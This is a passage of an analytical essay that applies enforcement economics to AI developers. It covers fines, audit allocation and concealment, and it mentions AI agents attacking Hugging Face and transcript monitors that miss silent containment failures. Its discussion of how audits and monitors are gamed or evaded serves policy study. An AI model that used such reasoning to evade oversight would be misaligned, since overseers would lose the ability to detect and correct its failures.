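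Civil liability depends on somebody suing. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face didn't sue, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. If a failure harms nobody outside the developer, there is no plaintiff.

The award in the example is also 400 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has allowed judges to compare punitive damages with the potential harm as well as the actual harm, so a court might accept that ratio if it took the possible disaster seriously. But the court would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. If the probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the right award is 400 instead of 4,000, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

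Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its systems do even if it was careful. Slabe has some sympathy for this but objects to relying on damages alone, arguing that they only move money between two parties and don't mark the conduct as wrong. He proposes a new criminal offence for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm. Companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions would have a defence, because he thinks that convicting careful and negligent developers alike would discourage useful work.

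Making the company prove its precautions puts the burden on the party that holds most of the evidence. But a prosecutor would first have to show that the AI system had caused harm above a threshold. Most class C failures end without conspicuous harm, so Slabe's offence would not cover them. Weil's proposal would cover somewhat more of them, if victims of minor harm were willing to sue.

### When the chance of detection is unknown

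A court that knows how investigators found one violation still can't tell how many similar ones they missed, but it may not need a precise estimate. Polinsky and Shavell found that when courts make mistakes, penalties based on the harm are usually safer than penalties based on the violator's gain. If a penalty is based on the gain and the harm is much larger, even a small underestimate of the gain can lead someone to commit a very damaging act.

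The same reasoning applies to mistakes about *p*. A fine of 20,000 for class C deters a developer that gains 100 as long as the true chance of detection is above 0.5%, a tenth of the assumed 5%. A fine of 2,000, which is just enough to cancel the gain, stops working once the true chance falls below 5%. So a court that sets the larger fine can overestimate *p* by a factor of up to the ratio of harm to gain and still deter the developer, but only if the developer can pay.

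Craswell notes that deterrence depends on the violator's own belief about *p*. A developer that has had several containment failures without any outsider noticing may think its chance of getting caught is much lower than 5%.

Setting penalties is also difficult when the enforcement authority doesn't know how hard each violator is to catch. Becker's argument for very high fines and few inspections assumes that all violators are equally easy to catch. In *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) drop this assumption and find that the argument necessarily holds only if the authority knows how hard someone will be to catch before it spends anything on investigating. If it finds out only after catching them, or never, fines below the maximum may be best.

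Imagine a violation that does 100 units of harm and a maximum fine of 10,000. Some companies are much better than others at staying out of sight. The numbers are only an illustration:

| Policy | Expected sanction for ordinary companies | Expected sanction for elusive companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inspections, catching 10% of ordinary and 1% of elusive violators, with a fine of 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
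| 100 inspections, catching 50% and 25%, with a fine of 300 | 150 | 75 |

The maximum fine gives elusive companies the right incentive, but ordinary companies face an expected fine ten times the harm they cause. They will avoid activities worth up to 1,000 to them that would cause only 100 units of harm. With more inspections and a lower fine, both groups face an expected fine close to the harm they cause, which may justify the cost of the extra inspections. If the court could recognise elusive companies after they were caught, 10 inspections would be enough, with a fine of 10,000 for elusive companies and 1,000 for everyone else.

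This is a good argument against maximum fines for minor or borderline violations. It is much weaker for class C, because society loses nothing if a developer stops hiding containment failures. It becomes somewhat stronger if courts often punish innocent developers, because developers might then abandon useful research to be safe.

### Keeping the worst violation the most expensive

Imposing the maximum fine for every offence also weakens what the economist George Stigler in 1970 called *marginal deterrence*, the incentive for someone who is going to offend anyway to choose a less harmful offence. Craswell observes that if every offence carries the same penalty, the only incentive left to do less harm is a lower chance of being punished.

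When more harmful violations are harder to detect, a uniform fine gives developers a reason to choose the more harmful ones. With a fine of 500 for every violation, the expected sanctions are 400 for class A, 150 for class B and 25 for class C. If a developer needs to save money and would save the same amount by cutting either product testing (class B) or the security of its internal systems (class C), it will cut security because the expected sanction is a sixth as large, even though a security failure does far more harm.

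If 500 is the most anyone can pay, the only way to restore the right order is to reduce the other fines. The expected sanction for class C can't exceed 25, so the fine for class B has to be below about 83 and the fine for class A below about 31. The limit for class A is harmless because the ideal fine is only 1.25. But the ideal fine for class B is 100, so lowering it means tolerating a few more skipped tests to avoid encouraging something worse. This matters only for developers choosing between class B and class C violations.

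In their 1994 paper on marginal deterrence, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png assumed that the authority monitors every level of an activity at the same rate but can punish the levels differently. They found that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm. A general review of an AI developer's logs resembles this, since it could turn up anything from a trivial error to a major breach. But if the review misses the worst acts more often, fines have to rise steeply with harm just to keep the expected penalty from falling.

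### What current laws allow

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that Illinois, California and New York have passed on the most advanced AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish required documents, make prohibited false statements, fail to report a covered incident or break their own safety frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. In the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

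The EU's limits are much higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, by the estimate in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

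The lowest chance of detection and punishment that can deter a violator is its gain divided by the maximum fine. The table lists amounts in dollars for the American laws and in euros for the EU.

| Maximum fine | Chance needed to deter a gain of 500,000 | Chance needed to deter a gain of 10 million | Largest gain a 5% chance can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (California, and a first violation in New York) | 50% | Impossible | 50,000 |
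| 3 million (later violations in New York) | 17% | Impossible | 150,000 |
| 15 million (EU, turnover up to 500 million) | 3.3% | 67% | 750,000 |
| 600 million (EU, turnover of 20 billion) | 0.08% | 1.7% | 30 million |

The state penalties alone are too small to deter a hidden violation that saves a developer even a modest amount. The harm could be far larger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a violation adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, its expected harm is $10 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the ideal fine is $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum.

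Both states considered higher limits. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, changes to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment lowering them in March. With a $10 million maximum, a 5% chance of punishment would have been just enough to cancel a $500,000 gain, but the chance now has to be 50% for a first violation.

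The state limits apply to each violation, so a developer with 80 violations could owe California up to $80 million. But this does more to deter frequent violations than rare ones, because a single catastrophic violation brings only one penalty. Both states vary the penalty with the severity of the violation, but only up to the maximum. Developers also have other reasons to comply, including lawsuits under older laws and the loss of customers.

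The EU's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited uses of AI, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. These include practices that affect the public directly, such as social scoring. Failures inside a developer's own systems would normally fall under the 3% limit, if they break the EU's rules at all.

Even that limit would be more than enough for most hidden violations by large companies if the Commission were willing to use it, but the record of European privacy law is discouraging. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, and that many of those fines ended up much smaller. Some of the companies investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, so the rate for investigated violators was presumably higher. But several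 authorities issued reprimands instead of fines even after confirming a violation.

### When higher fines stop helping

Lin and colleagues also built a model that seems, at first, to support low limits. It concerns companies that must remove a person's data from a trained AI model on request. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, so companies use approximate methods, and more thorough deletion makes the model less accurate. The company decides how thoroughly to delete the data, and an auditor decides how many tests to run. If *ε* measures how much influence the data still has and *m* is the number of tests, the chance of detection is roughly

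1 − *e*^(−*mε*)

With *ε* at 0.1, one test has about a 10% chance of detecting the remaining influence, and ten tests have about a 63% chance.

In Lin and colleagues' simulations, companies deleted data much more thoroughly when they faced small fines than when they faced none. Once the fine passed about twice the cost of a single test, further increases improved compliance only slightly, and by less and less. They write that very high fines can be "counterproductive", meaning that the fines impose costs on society without a proportionate improvement in compliance. They calibrated the model with a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so this threshold is a poor guide to the right fine for a real company.

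The effect of fines levels off because each further step in deletion reduces accuracy by more than the last. Reporting a containment failure is closer to a yes-or-no decision. A developer that gains 100 by staying silent and has a 5% chance of getting caught will ignore a fine of 500 or 1,500 but report the failure if the fine is 2,500. So if raising the fine for such a violation seems to have no effect, the increase may be too small. A better reason for caution about high fines is that they can lead companies to spend more on hiding violations.

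The deletion model also assumes that worse violations are easier to detect, since a company that deletes less leaves more for the auditor to find. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that, when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous, an auditor can run fewer tests as requests increase, because companies delete less thoroughly and their violations become more obvious. An auditor looking for class C failures could not count on worse violations being easier to detect.

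## Deciding what to inspect and what to investigate

A developer that gains 100 by hiding a containment failure, and loses at most 500 if caught, has a reason to report the failure only if the chance of detection is at least 20%. If the authority can't raise the fine, it has to raise that chance, and with a limited budget it has to choose where to look.

### Monitoring and investigation

An inspector who opens a log or visits a site doesn't know in advance whether there is a violation, let alone how serious it is. An investigator starts with a report of harm, which usually gives some idea of the damage. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, build their analysis on this difference. An authority can investigate severe violations more often than mild ones, but it can't target its monitoring in the same way.

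Let *m* be the chance that monitoring finds a violation, *t* the chance that somebody reports a violation that monitoring missed, and *i* the chance that the authority investigates and solves a reported case. The total chance of detection is

*p* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *t* × *i*

and the authority can adjust only *i* to the severity of the case. The table shows how this works if monitoring finds 5% of violations, the maximum fine is 500, people report every other violation and every investigation succeeds. The aim is an expected sanction equal to the harm.

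| Harm | Fine | Share of reports to investigate | Total chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | None | 5% |
| 25 | 500 | None | 5% |
| 100 | 500 | 16% | 20% |
| 400 | 500 | 79% | 80% |

For harms up to 25, monitoring is enough and the fine rises with the harm. Above 25, the fine is at its maximum and the authority has to investigate more. It should raise the fine to the maximum before it starts investigating, because fines are cheaper. Mookherjee and Png likewise would leave small offences to monitoring with graduated fines, and deter large ones with maximum fines and an investigation rate that varies with severity.

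### When nobody reports the worst violations

This arrangement fails if large violations go unreported. Mookherjee and Png conclude that the regulator must monitor if some degrees of the offence are not adequately reported, or if investigation costs too much. In the three-class example, the developer keeps quiet about Class C failures, so a victim or an insider would have to report them.

To reach a 20% chance of detection when people report only 10% of class C failures, the authority needs a monitoring rate of about 11%, even if it solves every reported case. If nobody reports any, it needs a rate of 20%. Monitoring at these rates is expensive because the authority can't tell in advance which records contain a class C failure, so it has to check a large share of them all. But the extra monitoring would also catch small violations, so the fine for a harm of 10 could fall from 200 to 50.

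Monitoring and investigation aren't always separate. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, California learned of about 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public. One reported violation can lead investigators to unreported ones, especially if the same company holds the records of both.

Software can also make monitoring more like investigation. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, explain that an authority can vary its effort if it sees a signal related to what the offender did. A developer could use a program to score every transcript by how alarming it looks and send the highest-scoring ones to human reviewers. That would help with agents that write openly about breaking into a server, but not much with silent failures, because their transcripts look ordinary.

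Bond and Hagerty object to the standard theory mainly because agencies can't hire investigators at short notice. A tax inspector may intend to audit every return with deductions above $100,000, but won't be able to if unusually many people claim that much. Suppose 100 companies can each gain 100 from a violation, the fine is 500 and the authority can investigate ten cases a year. If 20 companies violate the rule, each has a 50% chance of a fine and expects to lose 250, so they would do better to comply. If all 100 violate it, each expects to lose only 50, so none has a reason to stop.

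A wave of violations can therefore sustain itself. Bond and Hagerty find that setting lower penalties for moderate offences than for severe ones helps during such a wave, because some people who would have committed severe offences choose moderate ones instead. There are probably too few leading AI developers for a wave to occur among them, but one could occur among the many businesses that use AI. A developer running thousands of agents could also overwhelm its own reviewers.

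### Searching for one kind of violation or many

*Specific versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes specific enforcement, which can detect one kind of violation, from general enforcement, which can detect many, and shows that the two require different penalties. A police patrol is general, since an officer may come across anything from littering to robbery. When a regulator reruns a published safety test, the enforcement is specific, because the regulator learns little beyond whether the developer reported the score honestly.

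With specific enforcement, the authority can choose a separate detection rate for each type of violation, so Becker's argument for high fines and few inspections applies to each one. The authority can set the maximum fine for every violation and choose detection rates that make the expected sanction equal the harm. If the maximum fine is 500, it needs to detect 6% of class B violations, which each cause a harm of 30, and 0.2% of class A violations, which each cause a harm of 1.

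With general enforcement, the same inspections cover all classes of violation. If the authority needs a 20% detection rate to deter class C, it will also catch 20% of the violations in classes A and B, where fines of 5 and 150 are enough to deter them. Raising the class B fine to 500 would save no money, because the authority would still need the same inspections to deter class C. Shavell therefore finds that penalties should rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts.

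This works only if one search can find all three kinds of violation. Someone who reads customers' conversations with a chatbot will see many unsafe outputs but will never find a containment failure inside the company. A review of the developer's internal logs could reveal containment failures and perhaps the raw results of a misreported test. An authority that can run only one general search should therefore search the internal logs, unless class A violations do far more harm than in the example.

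### Dividing the inspection budget

Suppose the authority has enough money to raise the detection rate by five percentage points in one class.

| Class | Total harm | Extra harm caught by five more points | Cost per point at which the class is no better a choice than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe outputs | 100 | 5 | Same as A |
| B: skipped or misreported tests | 300 | 15 | 3 times A |
| C: unreported containment or security failure | 1,000 | 50 | 10 times A |

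The money is best spent on class C until an extra point of detection there costs ten times as much as in class A, or a little over three times as much as in class B. The current detection rate doesn't directly enter this calculation. A low rate might mean that evidence is scarce and each extra point is expensive, or that nobody has looked. After the July attack, OpenAI found that a review system it already had would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions, so its first few points of extra detection may have been quite cheap.

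The ranking depends heavily on the estimates of harm. If a class C failure happens only once every five years, raising the detection rate by five percentage points catches an average of 10 units of harm a year, fewer than in class B. If a class C failure has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster instead of 1%, the increase catches 5 units, the same as in class A. With 10,000 unsafe outputs a year, class A would be the best choice by far, at 500 units.

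Catching more violations also doesn't necessarily deter them. The developer that gains 100 by keeping quiet will continue to do so until the class C detection rate reaches 20%, 15 points above its current level. An authority that pays for only 10 of those points will catch more failures but deter none. If early detection can't prevent the harm, the authority should either pay for all 15 points or spend the money on another class.

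*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a similar choice for lenders and other institutions deciding which of an applicant's claims to verify. In the paper's model, the institution should spend where a little more checking would deter the group of would-be cheats most worth deterring, which isn't necessarily where the biggest fraud is possible. The rule assumes that each increase in checking deters no more people than the last, so it would go wrong for a single developer that responds only when the checking rate reaches 20%.

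### The cost of looking for rare failures

Five points of detection can take a great many inspections. If one record in 1,000 contains a violation and a check recognises half of the violations it reads, the chance of finding one in a given record is 0.0005. After *n* checks of randomly chosen records, the chance of at least one finding is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 6,000 checks. If the check recognises only 5% of violations, the number is about 60,000. Finding nothing in a few hundred records therefore says very little about whether the violations exist.

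Software can read 6,000 records cheaply, but people have to deal with its mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 records, 1% contain a violation. The software detects half of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other records.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, reviewers spend more than five hours per violation they find. When violations are ten times as rare, only about 1% of alarms are real, and finding each violation takes about 50 hours.

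Applying a second, independent check with the same error rates to the 545 alarms would leave about 25 real ones and 25 false ones, but three-quarters of the violations would now escape detection. Cutting the first check's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would also make about half the alarms real, while keeping all 50 real ones. For rare failures, a monitor that seldom raises false alarms can be more useful than one that recognises a few more violations.

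Reviewers who know that most alarms are false tend to dismiss them, and are usually right. OpenAI's staff may have reasoned this way about the security alert on June 27, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

False alarms also hurt the people accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that society benefits from more checking until there is just enough to deter cheating. Beyond that point, the benefit falls because further checking produces more false accusations. An institution that isn't harmed by those accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, but society does better with more checks and milder penalties. False alarms matter less when reviewers can clear an innocent developer quietly in half an hour than when an alarm leads to a public investigation.

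### Violators who respond to inspections

So far the violations have stayed fixed while the inspector chose where to look, but a violator who knows how the inspector chooses can adapt. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital decides how likely it is to audit each kind of access and how severely to punish violations. The employee knows those probabilities and picks the most rewarding violation. Punishment also hurts the hospital, since a fearful workplace may be less productive.

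The same reasoning applies to a developer that can save 100 either by skipping product tests (class B) or by neglecting internal security (class C). The authority has one inspector and can impose a fine of 500. An inspection of product testing always finds a violation if there is one, but an inspection of internal security finds an existing violation only a quarter of the time.

| Inspector's time spent on security | Expected sanction for skipping tests | Expected sanction for neglecting security | What the developer does |
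|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 62.5 | Neglects security |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | Complies |
| 90% | 50 | 112.5 | Skips tests |

An even split of inspection time leads the developer to neglect security, the more harmful violation. Because security failures are harder to find, the inspector has to spend 80% of the time on security to make the two violations equally unattractive. With a fine of 400, one inspector could not deter both. The best policy would then be to spend slightly more than 80% of the time on security, so that the developer skips tests instead. Allocating inspections this way can provide the marginal deterrence that a uniform fine does not.

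Authorities often choose a single inspection rate for everyone because it is simple and seems impartial. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that such a rate deters only those who would lose enough if caught. If *D* is the gain from cheating and *p* the rate at which audits catch it, that loss must be at least *D*/*p*. With a gain of 100 and a rate of 10%, audits deter a large company that would lose 1,000 in fines and reputation, but not a nearly bankrupt start-up that would lose 200. Deterring the start-up would require a rate of 50%.

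When audits are costly, the best uniform audit rate in their model usually still leaves some violations, so their presence doesn't prove that the audits have failed. But the model assigns the same value to deterring each violation. If the companies with the least to lose also take the greatest risks, the violations that remain under the uniform rate could cause most of the harm. The authority would then do better to inspect those companies more often, if it can identify them.

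When someone can cheat in two ways, auditing only one achieves little. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best way to allocate a fixed number of inspections across many overlapping ways to cheat is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. An authority with a short list of possible violations can still calculate the best allocation exactly.

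### Keeping the schedule secret

An auditor can announce how often inspections happen without announcing when they will happen. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds, which are meant to resemble six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor checks four of the rounds. The company can inflate its figure by five percentage points.

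When the company knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and inflated its reports in the other eight. The auditor never caught it, which follows directly from the set-up. When the auditor kept the rounds secret, a company that inflated every report was caught in all 30 simulations, usually within the first few rounds. So was a company that tried to guess which rounds would be checked.

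Secrecy works this well because the company cheats repeatedly. Rare failures are harder to catch than repeated ones, even when the checks are scheduled at random. If the company inflates only one report out of 12, four secret checks have a one-in-three chance of catching it.

More frequent checks don't help if each one rests on too little evidence. The auditor in the simulation allows for chance variation, and allows more when the sample is smaller. For a figure near 50%, the allowance is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 10 with 100. A company that reports on only 100 cases can therefore inflate its figure by 5 points in every round without the auditor flagging it. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the inflation at the first scheduled audit, but the same rule would flag an honest company that really had only 100 cases.

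Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor that checks every later round once it sees a suspicious gap. This halved the amount of misreporting in unaudited rounds, compared with checking every third round, when the company inflated every report. It was useless against a company that knew the regular audit dates, because the auditor never saw a gap. A stricter statistical threshold, used to reduce false alarms, delayed detection from an average of 2.7 rounds to 4.2 when the company picked the most flattering of five estimates each round.

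The simulation includes no profits or penalties, so it can't show which of these tricks a real company would choose. It does show that secret dates and larger samples solve different problems, so a regulator that adopts only one leaves the other problem unsolved.

### Evidence from customs and air pollution

Violators respond to inspections in practice. In 1990 the Philippine government tightened a scheme under which foreign inspectors checked imports from certain countries before shipment. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 had been exempt, and importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November.

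*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared imports from the nine countries in the scheme with imports from other countries. The share of imports entering in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, but the share going to export processing zones, where goods were exempt from duty, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

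The government lost about $36.8 million on the change over 15 months. It gained about $24.6 million, mostly in extra duties, but spent $28 million on additional inspections and lost $33.3 million in duties on goods that moved to the zones.

Products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes shifted the most to a new method of avoiding duty. Yang attributes this to the fixed cost of a new method, such as setting up a front company, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. If the same is true of AI developers, those with the most to gain from a violation will be the first to find a way around a new inspection. Most earlier studies of crime found little displacement, though, and Yang expects it to be large mainly when enforcement targets one method and leaves a good substitute.

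Polluters can also behave better only while somebody is measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring stations measure particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in the air, only one day in six, and it publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with the other five. Pollution near these stations was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap did not appear around stations that measured every day, and it disappeared when a station closed.

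An average gap of 1.6% is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the air had been clean, so the measurements were least accurate when a violation was most likely. Local governments may have contributed, since on days when the stations were measuring, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

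Unlike the Philippine importers, the polluters don't seem to have moved their activity. Zou found that they cut pollution on monitored days and polluted as usual on other days. Anyone who treats the monitored days as typical would still underestimate pollution. A developer that prepares for a scheduled safety inspection could similarly make its usual practices look safer than they are, without adding risk on other days.

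Measuring every day would have cost about $41,000 a year per station instead of $21,000, or roughly $12 million a year more across all the stations on the one-in-six schedule. Choosing the days at random and keeping them secret would stop polluters from preparing, but the agency had chosen a fixed cycle partly because random dates were harder to administer. Zou could detect the problem only because the satellite didn't depend on the stations' schedule. An outside auditor of an AI developer would likewise need some record that the developer can't adjust for the inspection.

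### Judging inspectors by the number of cases

Even a good plan for allocating inspections may fail if inspectors have a reason to ignore it. For example, an investigator with 100 working days could either close 100 class A cases, which together account for 100 units of harm, or spend all the days on one class C case, which accounts for 1,000. If the agency judges staff by cases closed, the investigator who chooses class A looks 100 times as productive.

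The class C case is also riskier for the investigator's career. If it has a 50% chance of failing, its expected value is still 500 units, five times that of the alternative, but the investigator may finish the year without a result.

Counting detections can also encourage inspectors to do too little work on the cases they choose. Buechel and Muehlheusser illustrate this with a model in which stricter monitoring deters more offenders. For example, among 100 companies, an inspector who catches 20% of violators might leave 80 companies breaking the rules and catch 16 of them. An inspector who catches 80% might leave only 20 breaking the rules and also catch 16. An agency that sees only the 16 detections has to pay both inspectors the same, so a self-interested inspector chooses the easier job.

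No payment scheme based on detections can get such an inspector to catch more than 50% of violators in this example, because beyond that point better monitoring deters so many companies that the number caught falls. Doubling the fine lowers the limit to 25%, because the higher fine deters more companies and the number caught peaks at a lower detection rate. Doubling the fine therefore doesn't reduce violations, and half the companies still break the rules.

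Inspectors who care strongly about preventing violations monitor intensively even without a bonus. A bonus for each detection can make them work less, because preventing fewer violations leaves more to detect. Their concern about violations may explain why many inspectors are thorough even when slacking would have no consequences for them.

*How to Deter Crimes?* gives the Irish police as an example of a real agency with such targets. In 2017 they reported missing their detection targets for burglary, robbery and assault but meeting the one for sexual offences. The paper adds that little is known about how well these targets work as incentives. Separate targets for each type of crime at least prevent an agency from making up for unsolved robberies with easy shoplifting cases.

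An AI regulator could set a separate target for class C failures, but with about one a year and a 5% chance of detection, even a good inspector would usually detect none. Weighting cases by harm would help more, though inspectors might then exaggerate the danger of what they found. A better measure would be the share of planted violations that an inspector finds. It shows how well the inspector searches, even in a year with no real class C failure, as long as the inspector can't tell which violations are planted.

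## When penalties lead to hiding instead of compliance

An inspector who finds most planted violations may still miss real ones that someone has tried to hide. In the examples so far, the chance of detection depended on the authority's effort and the kind of violation. Violators can also lower that chance themselves, and a larger penalty gives them more reason to do so.

### When hiding pays

Suppose the authority has raised the chance of detecting a containment failure to 20%, and a developer gains 100 by keeping quiet about one. With a fine of 500, the expected sanction is also 100, just enough to make the developer report the failure. Now suppose the developer can spend 30 on hiding the failure, which cuts the chance of detection to 5%.

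Let *p* be the chance of detection for an open violation, *p*ₕ the chance for a hidden one, and *c* the cost of hiding. Hiding pays whenever the reduction in the expected sanction exceeds its cost:

(*p* − *p*ₕ) × *f* > *c*

In the example, hiding saves the developer 0.15 × 500 = 75 and costs 30. The violation now costs 0.05 × 500 + 30 = 55 in total, so the developer keeps quiet.

| Fine | Cost of violating openly | Cost of violating and hiding | What the developer does | Chance that the authority finds the violation |
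|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 35 | Violates openly | 20% |
| 300 | 60 | 45 | Violates and hides | 5% |
| 500 | 100 | 55 | Violates and hides | 5% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 105 | Complies | No violation |

Raising the fine from 100 to 300 cuts the number of violations the authority finds by three-quarters, but this developer commits just as many. An authority that judged itself by its case count might think the fine had worked. If early detection would have prevented the 1,000 units of expected harm, the higher fine adds 150 units of harm, and the developer wastes another 30 on hiding. Any fine between 200 and 1,400 has this effect, because hiding is then cheaper for the developer than either complying or violating openly.

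The higher fine does make violating more expensive, so it deters developers with less to gain. A developer that gains 40 would violate at a fine of 100 but comply at 300. However, *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley, 1995) describes how a higher fine can increase the number of violations if hiding is a one-off purchase. For example, a speeding driver who has bought a radar detector can use it on every trip.

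A hypothetical developer has ten chances to break a rule, five worth 50 each and five worth 15 each. It can spend 150 once to hide its violations, which cuts the chance of detecting each one from 20% to 5%. If the fine is 100 per detected violation, the developer does best by committing only the five worth 50, without hiding them. If the fine is 200, it does best by paying to hide its violations and committing all ten. The higher fine reduces the developer's expected profit but doubles the number of violations.

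Larger fines give violators more reason to hide, so fines that rise with harm can make the most harmful violations the hardest to detect, even if all violations were equally easy to detect at first.

### Why the highest fine may not be best

In Becker's model, a high fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from the violator to the state. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) assumes that offenders can spend resources to avoid detection, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. As the fine rises, those who still offend spend more on hiding, which has no benefit to society.

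Stanley points out that this resembles marginal deterrence. If society counts the cost of hiding as part of the harm, an offender who hides commits a worse offence than one who doesn't, and a lower fine may encourage offenders to choose the less harmful option of offending without hiding.

Malik also found that avoidance costs can make it worthwhile to distinguish between offenders when some offences do more good than harm. For example, if hauling a pollutant away would have cost more than the damage it did, a court could choose not to penalise the firm, which would then have no reason to hide the pollution. But Sanchirico, in *Detection Avoidance* (2006), objects that firms would then have a reason to hide how much damage they had done.

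*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) extends Malik's model to the case where offenders' efforts to hide and the state's efforts to detect them reinforce each other. If offenders' hiding responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely, the maximum fine is always the best policy, as Becker thought. In that case, large fines with few inspections would provoke less hiding than small fines with many inspections.

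In Langlais's model, tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes. The increase can bring society closer to the ideal number of crimes, because the best available policy may deter some acts that do more good than harm. The case for maximum fines on AI developers depends partly on whether fines or inspections cause more hiding, and there seems to be little evidence on that.

Hiding can also affect how much harm a violator chooses to do. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled companies that fix prices and spend more on avoiding detection when fines go up. In their model, a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge customers more, but only if the authority also offers leniency to companies that confess.

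### Punishing the cover-up

Sanchirico argues that punishing hiding works less well than punishing robbery, because it gives offenders conflicting incentives. A penalty for destroying documents encourages them to destroy fewer, but also to take more care that nobody discovers the destruction.

Suppose the authority adds a second fine of 500 for hiding a containment failure, with a 10% chance of catching the hiding. This adds 50 to the expected cost of violating and hiding, for a total of 105, so the developer complies. But if the developer can cut that 10% to 2% by spending another 15 on covering its tracks, the total falls to 80 and it violates again. The second fine makes the violation more expensive, which will deter some other developers, but this one now spends 45 on hiding instead of 30.

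The authority could also punish the second cover-up, but the developer could then hide that cover-up too. Sanchirico's examples include the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then lied to the trial jury about having lied. To stop this with penalties alone, the authority would have to punish the cover-up more than the crime, the cover-up of the cover-up more still, and so on. Sanchirico writes that American sentencing guidelines tended to do the opposite. Courts also can't easily tell these layers apart.

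He would rather design the rules of evidence to make hiding less effective. Suppose that under a new rule, spending 30 on hiding lowers the chance of detection only to 15%, instead of 5%. At a fine of 500, hiding then saves the developer 25, which is less than the 30 it costs, so the developer reports the failure. The rule adds no new penalty, so it gives the developer nothing new to hide.

Some of these rules rely on the limits of memory. Inventing a detailed and consistent story is hard, and investigators can make it harder by refusing witnesses their notes while using notes themselves. Other rules rely on the difficulty of getting people to cooperate. A manager told to shred documents may secretly keep copies if they could be traded for a lighter sentence, which makes the company's shredding less effective. Sanchirico warns that a rule has to reduce the benefit of each extra dollar spent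 on hiding, because offenders may respond to a rule that only makes detection harder to avoid by trying harder.

Hiding evidence already burdens companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen cut costs by dismissing some of the employees who handled shredding, and its Houston accountants soon accumulated documents about their client Enron that company policy required them to destroy. Companies can instead avoid creating records, but then their staff forget what they agreed. An AI developer that stopped keeping its agents' transcripts would leave less evidence of violations but would find it harder to improve its models.

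Stanley is more optimistic about punishing concealment. He shows that if a court can easily observe how much an offender did to hide, society can always do better by setting penalties that make hiding unprofitable. For example, a police officer who stops a speeding driver can see the radar detector on the dashboard, so a higher fine for using one is easy to apply.

Stanley's assumption seems reasonable for some kinds of concealment by AI developers. If the law requires a company to keep certain logs for a year, an inspector can see that a log is missing, so a penalty should work fairly well. But if a manager discourages staff from writing down their safety concerns, an inspector may have nothing to observe. Sanchirico's approach is more promising in such cases, though he too would keep some penalties for concealment.

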